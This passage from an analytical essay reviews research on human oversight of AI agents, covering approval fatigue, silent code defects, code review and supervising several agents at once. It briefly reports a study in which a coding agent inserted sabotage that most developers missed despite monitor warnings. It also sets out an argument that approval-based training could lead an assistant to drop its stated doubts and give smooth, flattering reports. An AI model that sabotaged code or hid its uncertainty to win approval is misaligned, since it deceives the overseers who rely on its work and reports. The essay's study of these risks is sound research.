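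For the experiment, he hired 181 recruiters from an online freelance platform, paid them their usual rates (about $40 an hour on average) and offered a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each had an hour to go through 44 job applications and pick out the candidates whose mathematical ability was above a threshold. He built the applications from an OECD survey of adult skills that had measured each person's mathematics, so he knew the right answers. He randomly assigned the recruiters to work with no AI or with one that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time, and told them how accurate it was. Everyone judged four applications alone and then eight with their assigned AI, if any, and got feedback after each one. The main analysis covers the remaining 32, which they judged without feedback, and leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

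| AI accuracy | Advice followed | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | n/a | 72.3% | 20.2 |
| About 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 30.2 |
| About 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| Always right | 85% | 84.8% | 18.8 |

The AI rows give estimates adjusted for differences between the recruiters. The clearest result is that recruiters with the weaker AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than those without AI, a difference far too large to put down to chance. Those with the 85% AI took about as long as recruiters working alone. The title is a little misleading, because the better AI did not make people noticeably lazier than having no AI, while the weaker one made them work harder. The groups hardly differed in how many times they clicked to reveal more of an application.

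The evidence on accuracy is much weaker. Recruiters with the weaker AI were correct one percentage point more often than those with the better one. A gap at least that large would appear about half the time if the two groups were equally accurate. Dell'Acqua also scored decisions on a ten-point scale that took the recruiters' confidence into account. On that measure, the advantage of recruiters with the weaker AI was at the edge of statistical significance (p-values of 0.05 and 0.06, depending on the controls). Fatigue doesn't explain the pattern, because accuracy was no lower in the second half of the task than in the first.

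The 53% figure is hard to reconcile with the others. Recruiters with the weaker AI were right 75.4% of the time while following only 53% of its advice. If following the advice means making the same yes-or-no decision, they must have overruled more than nine in ten of the AI's mistakes. That seems unlikely for people who were right 72% of the time on their own, so the measure may record something other than agreement.

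Popular accounts have made the accuracy result sound firmer than it is. The HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the results "clear and striking". Ethan Mollick writes in *Co-Intelligence* that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than recruiters with none, but in Dell'Acqua's table they did slightly better. Jason Collins quotes Mollick's passage in a 2024 blog post, *Human-AI Collaboration*, and expects that the accuracy difference would not replicate, though he is more optimistic about the time difference. He also notes that Dell'Acqua described the two systems to recruiters in different words as well as different percentages. The better AI was described as having performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the weaker one as having performed "well" and made "some". The wording alone might have caused some of the extra effort.

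Collins goes further, concluding from the same table that the recruiters interfered too much and that the firm should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one. A firm that always followed the better AI would have got 85% of the decisions right, while the recruiters using it got only 74%. His conclusion seems right for screening applications on a single measurable skill. It applies less well to the invoice worker, who can check the amount against the purchase order instead of making a second guess from the same information.

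Dell'Acqua suggests that firms may sometimes get better results from lower-quality AI. Bainbridge had already considered making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, but thought it would be a mistake because operators would then stop trusting it. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* describes a less drastic version, a 2026 model by Singh and colleagues in which a firm gives up some current output to keep workers engaged, because engagement builds the skill it will need when the AI fails. In the invoice office, this would mean paying for some checks that, by the calculation, aren't worth making.

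### When skipping a check is a fault

A worker does nothing wrong by no longer checking an assistant if its error rate is known and low, its mistakes do little damage and are unrelated to each other, and the firm bears the losses. Few real cases meet all of these conditions.

The error rate is the hardest figure to get. If an assistant averages two errors a week, a worker who reads everything and catches 80% of errors will find none in about one week out of five, so a week without errors is weak evidence of a low error rate. To be 95% confident that the rate is below the break-even point of 0.625%, the worker would have to read about 600 invoices in a row without finding an error. That would take three weeks and cost $1,200, and an update from the vendor the week after could change the error rate. Many people decide how much to check before they have that much evidence. *Looks Fine to Me*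 includes a participant who started checking more carefully only after an AI cited an article that didn't exist, which "snapped me out of it". In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of an AI system for reviewing scientific literature, 22 of 63 participants said they would accept its summaries and reports without further checking, after a trial too short to show its error rate. The study suggests that fluent, confident and well-organised output can itself make people feel less need to check.

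If the assistant makes one error every two weeks, 0.25% of invoices are wrong, and a check pays for itself when a mistake would cost more than $1,000. The worker should therefore read the large invoices and can reasonably leave most of the small ones. How much participants in *Looks Fine to Me* checked depended on the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Confidence should affect checking only if it follows the error rate. Interest should not affect it, because a dull $60,000 invoice needs reading as much as an interesting one.

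Errors may also come in clusters. Suppose the assistant makes 25 errors in a 50-week year, all in the same week because a large supplier has changed its invoice layout. Reading ten randomly chosen invoices a week costs $1,000 a year. If the errors were scattered across the year, this would catch about one of them and save $400. With the cluster, the sample has about a two-in-three chance of catching an error in the bad week, and if the worker then reads the whole batch before any payments go out, the firm saves about $8,000. Allowing for the chance that the sample misses the cluster, the average saving is about $5,000 a year after the cost of reading the batch. So a worker who knows only the average error rate can't tell whether dropping the spot checks is sensible.

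Whether full checking is worthwhile also depends on whose losses are counted. Suppose each wrong invoice costs the firm $100 and the supplier, who waits weeks for the money, another $300. At two errors a week, full checking saves the firm only $160 for $400 of work, so a manager looking at the firm's accounts would cancel it. If the suppliers' losses are included, full checking saves $640. The Hand formula, which some American courts use to decide whether a precaution was worth taking, includes those losses.

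## Approving work without evaluating it

People who skip a check usually know they have skipped it, but someone can also go through the motions of checking without evaluating the work. Suppose the invoice worker spends an hour on Thursday's batch. The worker asks the assistant for a summary and reads it, asks whether the totals are right and is told they are, then scrolls through the invoices and clicks "approve" forty times, but never compares an amount with a purchase order.

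*Looks Fine to Me* distinguishes three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they evaluated the work. Behavioural oversight is what an observer could record them doing to evaluate it, such as rereading the requirements, running a test or questioning the assistant. Effective oversight is finding and correcting the errors in the work. A worker can spend an hour feeling careful and looking careful to an observer, yet be unable to catch a wrong amount.

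A worker can also review carefully and leave almost no trace. Someone who looks at one invoice for three minutes without touching the keyboard may be working out why the freight charge is too high. In a week when the assistant makes no mistakes, a worker who reads every line gets the same result as one who reads nothing. If the assistant averages two errors a week, about one week in seven will have none, so the firm can't judge its reviewer by a single week's outcome.

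### Code that passed its checks

The researchers first interviewed 12 regular AI users about times when they had accepted its output without evaluating it. The interviewees mentioned short prompts, skimmed summaries and slouching as signs that they had stopped evaluating. None of these signs is reliable, since someone who knows exactly what they want may also write a short prompt.

The researchers then ran an experiment with 36 people aged 19 to 35, most of whom rated their Python programming skill as intermediate. Each participant did six short programming tasks by asking an AI agent to write the code. The code had to pass an automatic check before they could hand it in, and the researchers had told them that the check covered only basic functionality. On two tasks the agent's code was correct. On two it had an error that made the check fail, and a comment explained the problem. On the other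 two it had a silent defect, an error that the check did not catch. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs or question the agent.

One task was to add up what a member owed, and the faulty code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example supplied with the task might not expose this, and neither might asking the agent to check its work. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose the error, because the balance should be zero.

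Participants fixed the silent defects in 28 (39%) of the 71 affected tasks with usable results. The table shows how far they got.

| What participants did | All 71 tasks | First round (36) | Second round (35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required one | 65 | 33 | 32 |
| Checked something relevant to the requirements | 40 | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the error | 35 | 15 | 20 |
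| Recognised the error | 30 | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed the error | 28 | 10 | 18 |

The last row includes two errors that participants fixed without a targeted test. Nearly everyone did something that looked like oversight. When they failed, it was most often because the extra check was unrelated to what could go wrong, as when they asked the agent to "check" the code in general. In five cases they had the result that revealed the error but misread it. In the invoice office, asking the assistant to list every supplier whose bank details changed this month is a relevant check, unlike a generic request to confirm that the batch is correct. But the list only helps if the worker reads it and can recognize a suspicious change.

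Between the rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. In the second round they fixed 51% of the silent defects, up from 28%. They were no more likely to make an extra check, but they targeted their checks better and understood the results better. Because everyone got the feedback, the experiment can't separate its effect from that of practice.

Their confidence reflected very little of this. On 34 of the 43 silent defects they missed (79%), participants rated their confidence that the solution met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was almost as high on the defects they missed as on the ones they fixed, and seeing their first-round results did not noticeably lower it. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, but only for comparing the same person's work across tasks. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and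 missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they fixed. A manager therefore learns little by asking the invoice worker "Are you sure?" but might get a useful answer by asking "Did you check this batch more closely than last week's?" However, participants gave the ratings after each task, so finding an error may have made them feel more thorough.

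Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. Participants also wore eye-tracking glasses and a smartwatch, but data from neither device reliably indicated whether a person would catch the defect.

The experiment gives some indication of how long people stay more careful after a visible failure. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The researchers suggest that a visible failure briefly revives people's scrutiny and that one success may be enough to end it. But participants also fixed about four in ten of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round, so if the extra scrutiny had simply worn off, they should have fixed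 about that share again, far more than one in eleven. The 11 tasks came from only six people, and difficulty varied greatly between tasks, with participants fixing 75% of the silent defects in the easiest and 8% in the hardest. The gap remained after an adjustment for difficulty, but six people are too few to show that a success after a failure leaves reviewers worse at catching defects than they were at the start. The researchers themselves call the result suggestive.

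The 39% figure could be too high or too low for an office. A third of the tasks contained a silent defect, compared with one invoice in a hundred, and people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. But the participants were young, the problems were small and nothing depended on the answers. One participant said the tasks felt low stakes and did not seem to need much effort. An experienced clerk reading invoices from familiar suppliers might well do better. The invoice firm's worker must catch at least half of the errors for full checking to save more than it costs, and the participants as a group managed that only in the second round.

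### Approval fatigue

Many agents ask for permission before they act so that the user can stop anything harmful. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how this leads to approval fatigue, in which, after enough requests, people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. At the time, Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file, and users accepted 93% of those requests. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the share at 97%.

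A high approval rate does not by itself show that users have stopped checking requests. If three requests in a hundred deserve refusal, a perfect reviewer approves 97%. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, so they do object to some proposals. A plan usually gives them more choices to disagree with than a request to run one command does.

Better evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the request on the screen changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. That resembles a vigilance decrement, but the testers who got through fifty requests may have been the ones who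 clicked fastest, in which case part of the fall reflects differences between testers rather than fatigue.

These figures imply that an approval is very weak evidence that a request is safe. Claude Code users approve 97% of all requests, and the testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous ones. If 1 in 1,000 requests is dangerous, about 0.9 in 1,000 approved requests are dangerous too. This estimate is rough because it combines two different groups of people, but it would have to be far off for the approvals to be much of a safeguard.

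Anthropic published the experiment to explain why, from August 2026, an automatic classifier would replace these requests by default on several of its plans. The company therefore had a reason to choose a test on which people do badly. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk, and a developer who did would presumably read more closely. Other figures in the post, which don't depend on the experiment, suggest that many real users have little patience for the requests. A quarter of interactive sessions begin in a mode that skips them.

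### Whether experienced users watch less or watch differently

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's agents. According to The Decoder's news report on that analysis, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code run without asking for any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from about 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is one prompt and everything the agent does in response. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which people stop approving each step beforehand and instead intervene when something goes wrong.

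The increase in interruptions is some evidence for that reading, because people have to notice something before they can interrupt it. But people who have switched off approval requests can no longer stop the agent by refusing one, so some of the additional interruptions may simply replace refusals. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the agent enough to keep using it, and they may have been more trusting from the start.

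Turns may also get longer with experience. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, a novice's prompt led to about five agent actions and an expert's to about twelve. Expertise here means knowledge of the task, not time spent using the tool. If turns lengthened as much with time on the tool, interruptions would fall from 1 per 100 actions to 0.75. Experienced users would then be stepping in less often relative to the work done, even though they interrupt a larger share of turns.

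Skill at the task seems to matter more than experience with the tool. In *Looks Fine to Me*, beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The percentages are imprecise, because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Anthropic's larger dataset shows a similar pattern. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 4% of novices' and 15% of experts' ended in verified success. However, an AI model rated the users' expertise from the transcripts, partly by whether they corrected the agent, so the ratings already reflect some of the oversight they are supposed to predict.

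Most likely, long-standing users watch an agent differently, but using it for longer does not teach them to catch more of its errors. In the invoice office, a clerk with ten years in accounts can probably step back safely and intervene when something looks odd. A new employee who has only ever delegated the work may become just as relaxed within months without having learned to recognize when something is wrong.

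### Twice the output and no more reverts

If people approve work without evaluating it, the errors should turn up later. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) looked for them at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer had called for engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the product. The researchers followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers cautiously estimate that AI use accounts for roughly a 1.5-fold increase, with the rest due to changes that affected everyone at the company.

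The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. By the end, automated reviewers covered about 84% of pull requests.

The totals suggest that the reviewers had not become lazy. A 21% share of 3.1 times as many pull requests is about two thirds more commented reviews than before, roughly in line with the growth in reviewers. The median reviewer wrote about three a month throughout. Most of the additional pull requests got a silent approval or no human review. By the same arithmetic, the number of pull requests that no human reviewed grew about ninefold. About half of all pull requests had already received a silent approval before the change. A reviewer who approves without comment may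 also have read everything and found nothing wrong, so the share of silent approvals measures behavioural oversight and is weak evidence of how effective that oversight was.

The errors did not appear in the data He and colleagues could see. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

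If human review had been the main thing keeping broken code out of the product, cutting it back this far should have caused visible breakage within months, but reverts stayed flat. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. A sceptic about code review could go further and say that much of the old reviewing had never caught many errors, so losing it did little harm.

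But a change is reverted only when somebody notices a fault, traces it to that change and decides to undo it. The revert rate therefore leaves out faults that customers put up with and code that works today but will be hard to modify next year. Similarly, the invoice firm would miss most overpayments if it measured errors by supplier complaints, because overpaid suppliers seldom call. The number of reverts also rose even as their share of changes fell. The researchers estimate that by April 2026 AI use had raised reverts per developer 1.4-fold and all pull requests 1.8-fold. And people who are too busy to look closely at a change before merging it may also be too busy to do so afterwards.

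Other studies of pull requests, mostly in open-source projects, have mixed results. Some suggest that people engage more with AI-written code when they do review it. He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author and found that those the company labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents attracted more comments than those from humans, but were merged faster.

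Whether people review AI-written code seems to depend on who submits it and what it does. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, across 224 organisations, AI-written pull requests were typically about eight percentage points less likely to get a human review. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a minority of prolific contributors may account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review. It also found that contributors with little stake in the code received the least scrutiny, although a careful project would want to check their work more closely.

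*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the typical project in its sample merged almost nothing without review. Among the projects that did skip reviews, 69% of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed but only 25% of their bug fixes, which suggests that people were saving their attention for riskier changes. But people rely on tests when they decide how closely to review everything else. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* said that once the tests and the check had both passed, "I assumed the solution was correct". If an agent writes a weak test and nobody reads it, later reviewers will have a false reason to look less closely.

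### Whether oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem gets worse over time, because overseeing AI agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires. An agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so people take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced developers who trusted an agent's plan as a guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Each shortcut gives people less practice at looking for evidence and doubting claims, which makes the shortcuts harder to do without.

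This argument implies that approving work without evaluating it should wear people down, which is a narrower claim than the slogan "oversight degrades the overseer." An invoice worker who compares each amount with its purchase order practises the skill the job needs, while one who clicks "approve" forty times does not. A firm that got its workers to evaluate would therefore not face the same decline. Much of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues collect also concerns people who use AI to write or solve problems. Showing that oversight itself causes the decline would require testing overseers before and after months of overseeing.

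Their most original point concerns what happens to the approvals afterwards. Developers commonly train AI models on human feedback, and they often judge agents by signals such as how frequently users disapprove. Suppose the invoice assistant can report on a batch in two styles. The candid report lists three invoices that it was unsure about, and the smooth one says that all 200 match. An alert worker approves 90% of the candid reports and 85% of the smooth ones, because the smooth ones sometimes look too good. A tired worker approves 60% of the candid reports, sending the rest back to avoid dealing with the doubtful invoices, and 95% of the smooth ones. If *t* is the share of reports that go to tired workers, the approval rates are

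candid: 0.90 − 0.30*t*

smooth: 0.85 + 0.10*t*

The smooth style does better as soon as *t* exceeds one eighth. A developer who trained the assistant to win approval would then be teaching it to leave out its doubts, which makes the next batch harder to evaluate and easier to approve. Mitchell and colleagues explain that this can happen without anyone intending it, as long as the approval the developer measures differs from the correct, scrutinised work the developer wants.

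Nobody has yet shown this whole loop operating, but some of its parts have support. Mitchell and colleagues cite work in which users preferred and trusted AI models that were more inclined to validate them. The loop also depends on developers continuing to reward smooth reports. A developer who independently tested a sample of approved work would find errors that the smooth reports did not reveal, and could stop rewarding such reports.

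Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, the first being that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often as part of a long plan already under way. They add that agents are changing too fast for people's habits to keep up. The evidence on experience partly supports them. People do adapt to agents, but so far they seem to do so by giving agents more freedom, and the participants in *Looks Fine to Me* who had used agents most were no better at finding defects. However, participants in that study improved quickly between rounds once somebody showed them what they had missed, which supports the objection.

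Better tools, such as those that give users clearer explanations and fuller records of what the agent did, are only part of the answer. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks and rotation as well as design changes, because explanations can be wrong, people seldom read them closely, and a good interface doesn't help someone at the end of a six-hour session. In five cases, for example, participants saw a result that exposed the defect but misread it. When the automatic check failed and a comment explained why, though, participants readily identified the faulty code. Tools that make silent errors visible seem much more promising than tools that give people more to read, but they work only for errors that someone thought to test for.

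The broadest objection is that AI systems will become reliable enough to make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this assumes advances nobody has demonstrated, and that training on human preferences cannot make systems that reliable while tired people supply the preferences. The first part of that reply may not hold for long, given how quickly agents are improving, and a low enough error rate already makes most checks a waste of money for the invoice firm. Their other argument, which doesn't depend on the error rate, is that agents serve people whose needs conflict, so some apparent failures are disagreements about what the agent should have done. Even if an assistant never misread an invoice, someone would still have to decide whether to pay a supplier whose last delivery arrived damaged.

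## Supervising several assistants and worrying about delegated work

So far the invoice worker has overseen one assistant, but an agent leaves its supervisor with time to spare, so many people start a second. People can seldom do two tasks at once when both need reading and judgment. A person can walk and talk at the same time because walking takes little thought, but someone who checks an invoice while answering a question about a supplier's statement is switching between the two.

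Psychologists measure the effect of switching tasks by comparing people's responses just after a switch with their responses when the task stays the same. Responses after a switch are slower and contain more errors. This difference, called the switch cost, shrinks when people have time to prepare but usually doesn't disappear. Thoughts about the earlier task can also linger, which the organisational researcher Sophie Leroy named attention residue in 2009. Supervising agents involves many unfinished tasks, and Leroy found that people had trouble leaving an unfinished task behind and did worse on the next one as a result.

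Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 people in Microsoft's research organisation who regularly run several coding agents at once. On average, they estimated that 45% of their coding time went to parallel sessions, and most of them typically ran three. They usually started another agent because they didn't want to sit idle while the first one worked. One, with five or six agents running, was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine".

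All 14 participants described extra work in coordinating and monitoring the agents. They most reliably missed errors and requests for clarification, which needed an immediate response, and some returned to an agent to find that it had been waiting for an answer. One participant had forgotten what they had told the first agent by the time they returned to it. Another found that when agents did overlapping work, reconciling the results took longer than doing the tasks one after another. With each approval request, the user must also either interrupt other work or leave the agent waiting, and many requests lead to approval fatigue.

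### An hour with three agents

Suppose the invoice worker runs three agents at once. One enters a batch of ten invoices, one compares suppliers' statements with the firm's records, and one drafts replies to suppliers' questions. Assume that each time the worker returns to an agent, it takes two minutes to find the right window and recall what the agent was doing.

| Minutes | What the worker does | What the agents do |
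|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | Gives each agent its instructions, two minutes each | Start at minutes 2, 4 and 6 |
| 6–10 | Waits, and reads a colleague's message | The invoice agent finishes at minute 10 |
| 10–21 | Gets into the invoices, checks three | The statement agent stops with a question at minute 15 |
| 21–25 | Gets into the statements, answers the question | The statement agent resumes after a ten-minute wait |
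| 25–36 | Gets back into the invoices, checks three more | The reply agent finishes its drafts at minute 30 |
| 36–46 | Gets into the drafts, reads and sends them | The statement agent continues |
| 46–60 | Gets back into the invoices, checks the last four | The statement agent finishes at minute 55, unnoticed |

The worker spends ten minutes of the hour recovering context. Leaving the other agents alone until all ten invoices were checked would have saved four of those minutes, but the statement agent would have waited 31 minutes instead of ten. The interruptions therefore take little of the worker's time here, but they may do more harm to accuracy. Suppose the worker normally catches 80% of wrong invoices but only 50% on the first invoice after each return from another agent. Two of the ten invoices come straight after a return, so the average falls to 74%. If the whole week went like this,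 the saving from checking every invoice would fall from $240 to $192. The 50% is a guess, but the example shows how a few seconds of attention residue could matter more than the lost minutes.

The example also puts a limit on how many agents one person can supervise. If an agent works for *r* minutes before it needs the worker, and the worker then spends *w* minutes on its output, the worker can keep at most

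(*r* + *w*) / *w*

such agents busy. The invoice agent took 8 minutes to enter ten invoices, and the worker needs 32 minutes to get into them and check them all, so the limit is 1.25. Someone who kept five such agents busy would have two minutes for each batch of ten, and getting back into the work would use up both.

Faster agents lower the limit, because *r* shrinks while reading takes as long as before. Long and colleagues cite measurements in which coding agents produced 34 to 47 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, while an adult reads about 5. People who supervise several agents at once can read only part of the output, so how well they supervise depends on which part they choose.

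### Two tasks at once in the laboratory

Laboratory work on sustained attention has mostly used one task at a time. In *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, Rann and Almor (2025) gave students two at once. Letters appeared on one screen, and the students pressed a pedal for every letter except X. On another screen, they steered a cursor to follow a moving target. The session lasted about twelve minutes, about one letter in five was an X, and the gap between letters was one, two or four seconds.

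The 56 students in the analysis pressed for about 98% of the letters that called for a press, and this share stayed level throughout. But they pressed more and more slowly at every pace, a vigilance decrement that would not have shown up in the hit rate alone. The X is a better stand-in for a wrong invoice, because the right response is to hold back from a routine action, much like not clicking "approve". Students pressed anyway on about 29% of the X's. They got better at holding back and then worse with gaps of one or four seconds, but stayed level with two-second gaps. Rann and Almor think that the fast pace overloaded people, the slow one let their alertness fall, and the middle one balanced the two. Steering also improved at first, then slipped at the two slower paces.

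The students held back on 78% of the X's when they did the letter task alone and on 71% when they did a second task as well. Everyone did the single task first, so Rann and Almor warn against drawing firm conclusions from the difference. In a second experiment, they added steering practice and removed the two-second gap. Hits then stayed level at the slow pace and, on weaker statistical evidence, rose and fell at the fast pace.

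Both tasks ran at their own speed, whereas the invoice worker can let an agent wait. But the people Long and colleagues interviewed were reluctant to keep their agents waiting, and one described responding late as "wasting my agent's time".

### A dashboard for several agents

If much of the difficulty is keeping track, software could do some of the tracking. Long and colleagues built a tool, also called ParallelPilot, to do this. It proposes a plan that marks which tasks depend on each other or change the same files. It then logs each agent's session, and its dashboard flags agents that have finished, asked a question or got stuck.

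They tested it on 16 developers from their own company, most of them fairly new to running agents in parallel. Each developer spent up to 20 minutes on a small project with the tool and up to 20 on another without it, and the researchers varied the order. Each project had six tickets, or written requests for software changes.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
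| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| "I was context-switching, not progressing" (1–7) | 3.81 | 2.25 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed them (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |

The rate of completing tickets rose by 63%. The number completed rose less, by 36%, partly because people who finished all six had nothing left to do. Participants also ran about one more agent at once at their peak. Their ratings of how much control they had and how well their interventions redirected an agent rose too, but both increases were small enough to be chance. With only 16 people, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement in either.

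The participants' explanations are more informative than the non-significant result. The dashboard showed them that an agent had finished or stopped, but they still had to read its work to judge whether it had taken the right approach. Some missed the tedious checking that the tool had made unnecessary, because going from session to session to work out what each agent was doing had kept the details fresh in their minds. One described this loss as "giving up my internal representation". Another found that having a plan on the screen made them keep moving forward and inspect less. The plant operators Bainbridge described had a similar problem when they had to take over without a current picture of the process.

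Nobody in the experiment had to review code. The researchers checked that completed tickets matched actual changes, but they did not measure how many defects the changes contained or how well participants understood them. So the 63% gain is in output, and the effect on oversight is unknown. Better alerts may not improve oversight much. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Even among those who saw explicit warnings from a monitor, 56% accepted the malicious code.

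The tool may have helped partly by teaching people to work out which tasks conflict before starting any agents. Six of the eight participants who used it first said they applied what they had learned when they later worked without it, which would have narrowed the measured gap. The ratings are weaker evidence than the ticket counts, because participants knew which condition contained their colleagues' new tool.

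### "AI brain fry"

Keeping up with several agents can also be exhausting. The *Harvard Business Review* article *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) gave this exhaustion its popular name. Its evidence comes from a Boston Consulting Group (BCG) survey of 1,488 full-time workers at large American companies.

Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of respondents who used AI said they had at some point experienced mental fatigue from "excessive use of, interaction with, and/or oversight of AI tools" beyond their cognitive capacity. Respondents had to judge the cause of their fatigue as well as report it. The question also combined using AI with overseeing it, so the 14% figure can't show how much of the fatigue came from oversight.

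Rogelberg (2026), in *‘AI brain fry’ is real*, reports that workers whose AI use required a lot of oversight put in 14% more mental effort than others, and reported 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. People who used up to three AI tools said that their productivity had risen, while those who used four or more reported a sharp drop. The number of tools doesn't show how many agents someone supervises, however, because a person can run six agents inside one tool. People may also add a fourth tool because the first three aren't working for them.

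Among those who reported brain fry, 34% intended to leave their company, compared with 25% of the rest. Unhappy employees may be quicker to say that their tools exhaust them, so the fatigue may not be what makes people want to leave. The estimate that poor decisions cost a company with $5 billion in revenue $150 million a year comes from a report that the research firm Gartner published in 2018, before these tools existed, and not from the survey.

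BCG has a commercial interest in how companies respond. Bedard, a partner there, told Rogelberg that companies should redesign roles and train staff rather than give up AI, and companies hire consultants to help with that. This interest doesn't mean the fatigue is imaginary, and several of the developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed independently described being tired or overwhelmed. But it is a reason to want the same result from researchers without a commercial stake. In BCG's *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, a short summary of the article, the firm claims only that AI tools "may be causing" the exhaustion. It also says that AI can help workers avoid emotional exhaustion when it replaces repetitive tasks. The invoice worker might therefore feel better after handing over the typing and worse after taking on two more agents.

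### Watching over the work after hours

While complacent people think too little about delegated work, others can't stop thinking about it. Zhang, Li and Chen (2026), in *When AI works, employees worry*, introduce the term "AI process vigilance" for continued concern outside working hours about work delegated to AI. Their 12-item scale covers following the work's progress, worrying about its quality, expecting errors and feeling a loss of control. This differs from what psychologists mean by vigilance, because a high score means that someone is concerned about the work, not that they would notice an error in it.

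Zhang and colleagues surveyed 742 people who used AI for work at least weekly and worked partly or mostly from home, and 642 of them completed a second survey seven weeks later. Participants first reported how available AI tools were and how much they depended on delegating to them. In the second survey, they reported on their vigilance, rumination (repetitive thoughts about work in free time), ability to switch off, and recovery from work.

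People who depended more on delegation at the start reported more vigilance later, with a correlation of 0.55. More vigilance went with more rumination, more rumination with more difficulty switching off, and more difficulty switching off with poorer recovery. Zhang and colleagues found no reliable sign that a preference for separating work from private life weakened the link between vigilance and rumination, though they had expected it to.

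The links are moderate one by one, but the full chain is very weak. Each estimate gives the difference, in standard deviations, that goes with a one-standard-deviation difference in the previous step. Multiplying them from AI availability through delegation, vigilance, rumination and switching off to recovery gives

0.486 × 0.426 × 0.411 × (−0.392) × 0.402 ≈ −0.013

so a person whose AI tools were one standard deviation more available would recover about a hundredth of a standard deviation less well by this route. The overall correlation between vigilance and recovery is much larger, at −0.35, so the survey says more about people who worry than about people who merely have AI at hand.

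Even that larger correlation does not show that worrying about delegated work spoils recovery. An anxious disposition could produce both. If anxiety correlated at 0.6 with vigilance and at −0.58 with recovery, and nothing else connected them, vigilance and recovery would correlate at −0.35, as in the survey. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, tenure, workload and how often people used AI and worked remotely, but not for anxiety. Poor recovery could also cause the worry, since people who sleep badly and start the day tired may find it harder to stop worrying about work.

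Zhang and colleagues surveyed people twice but measured vigilance, rumination, switching off and recovery only in the second survey, so they can't show that any of these changed, or which came first. A model in which poor recovery leads to rumination and vigilance fitted the data worse than their own. But a good fit shows only that a causal explanation is compatible with the correlations, and other explanations may fit just as well. Their measurement model also fits almost perfectly, which is unusual for survey data and makes an independent replication more valuable.

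An employer could get better evidence by letting a randomly chosen half of a team leave agents running overnight and comparing how sleep and worry change in each half. For now, the survey supports only the conclusion that many people who delegate a lot to AI report that they keep thinking about the work, and that those who keep thinking about it tend to feel less rested.

### Worrying and still missing errors

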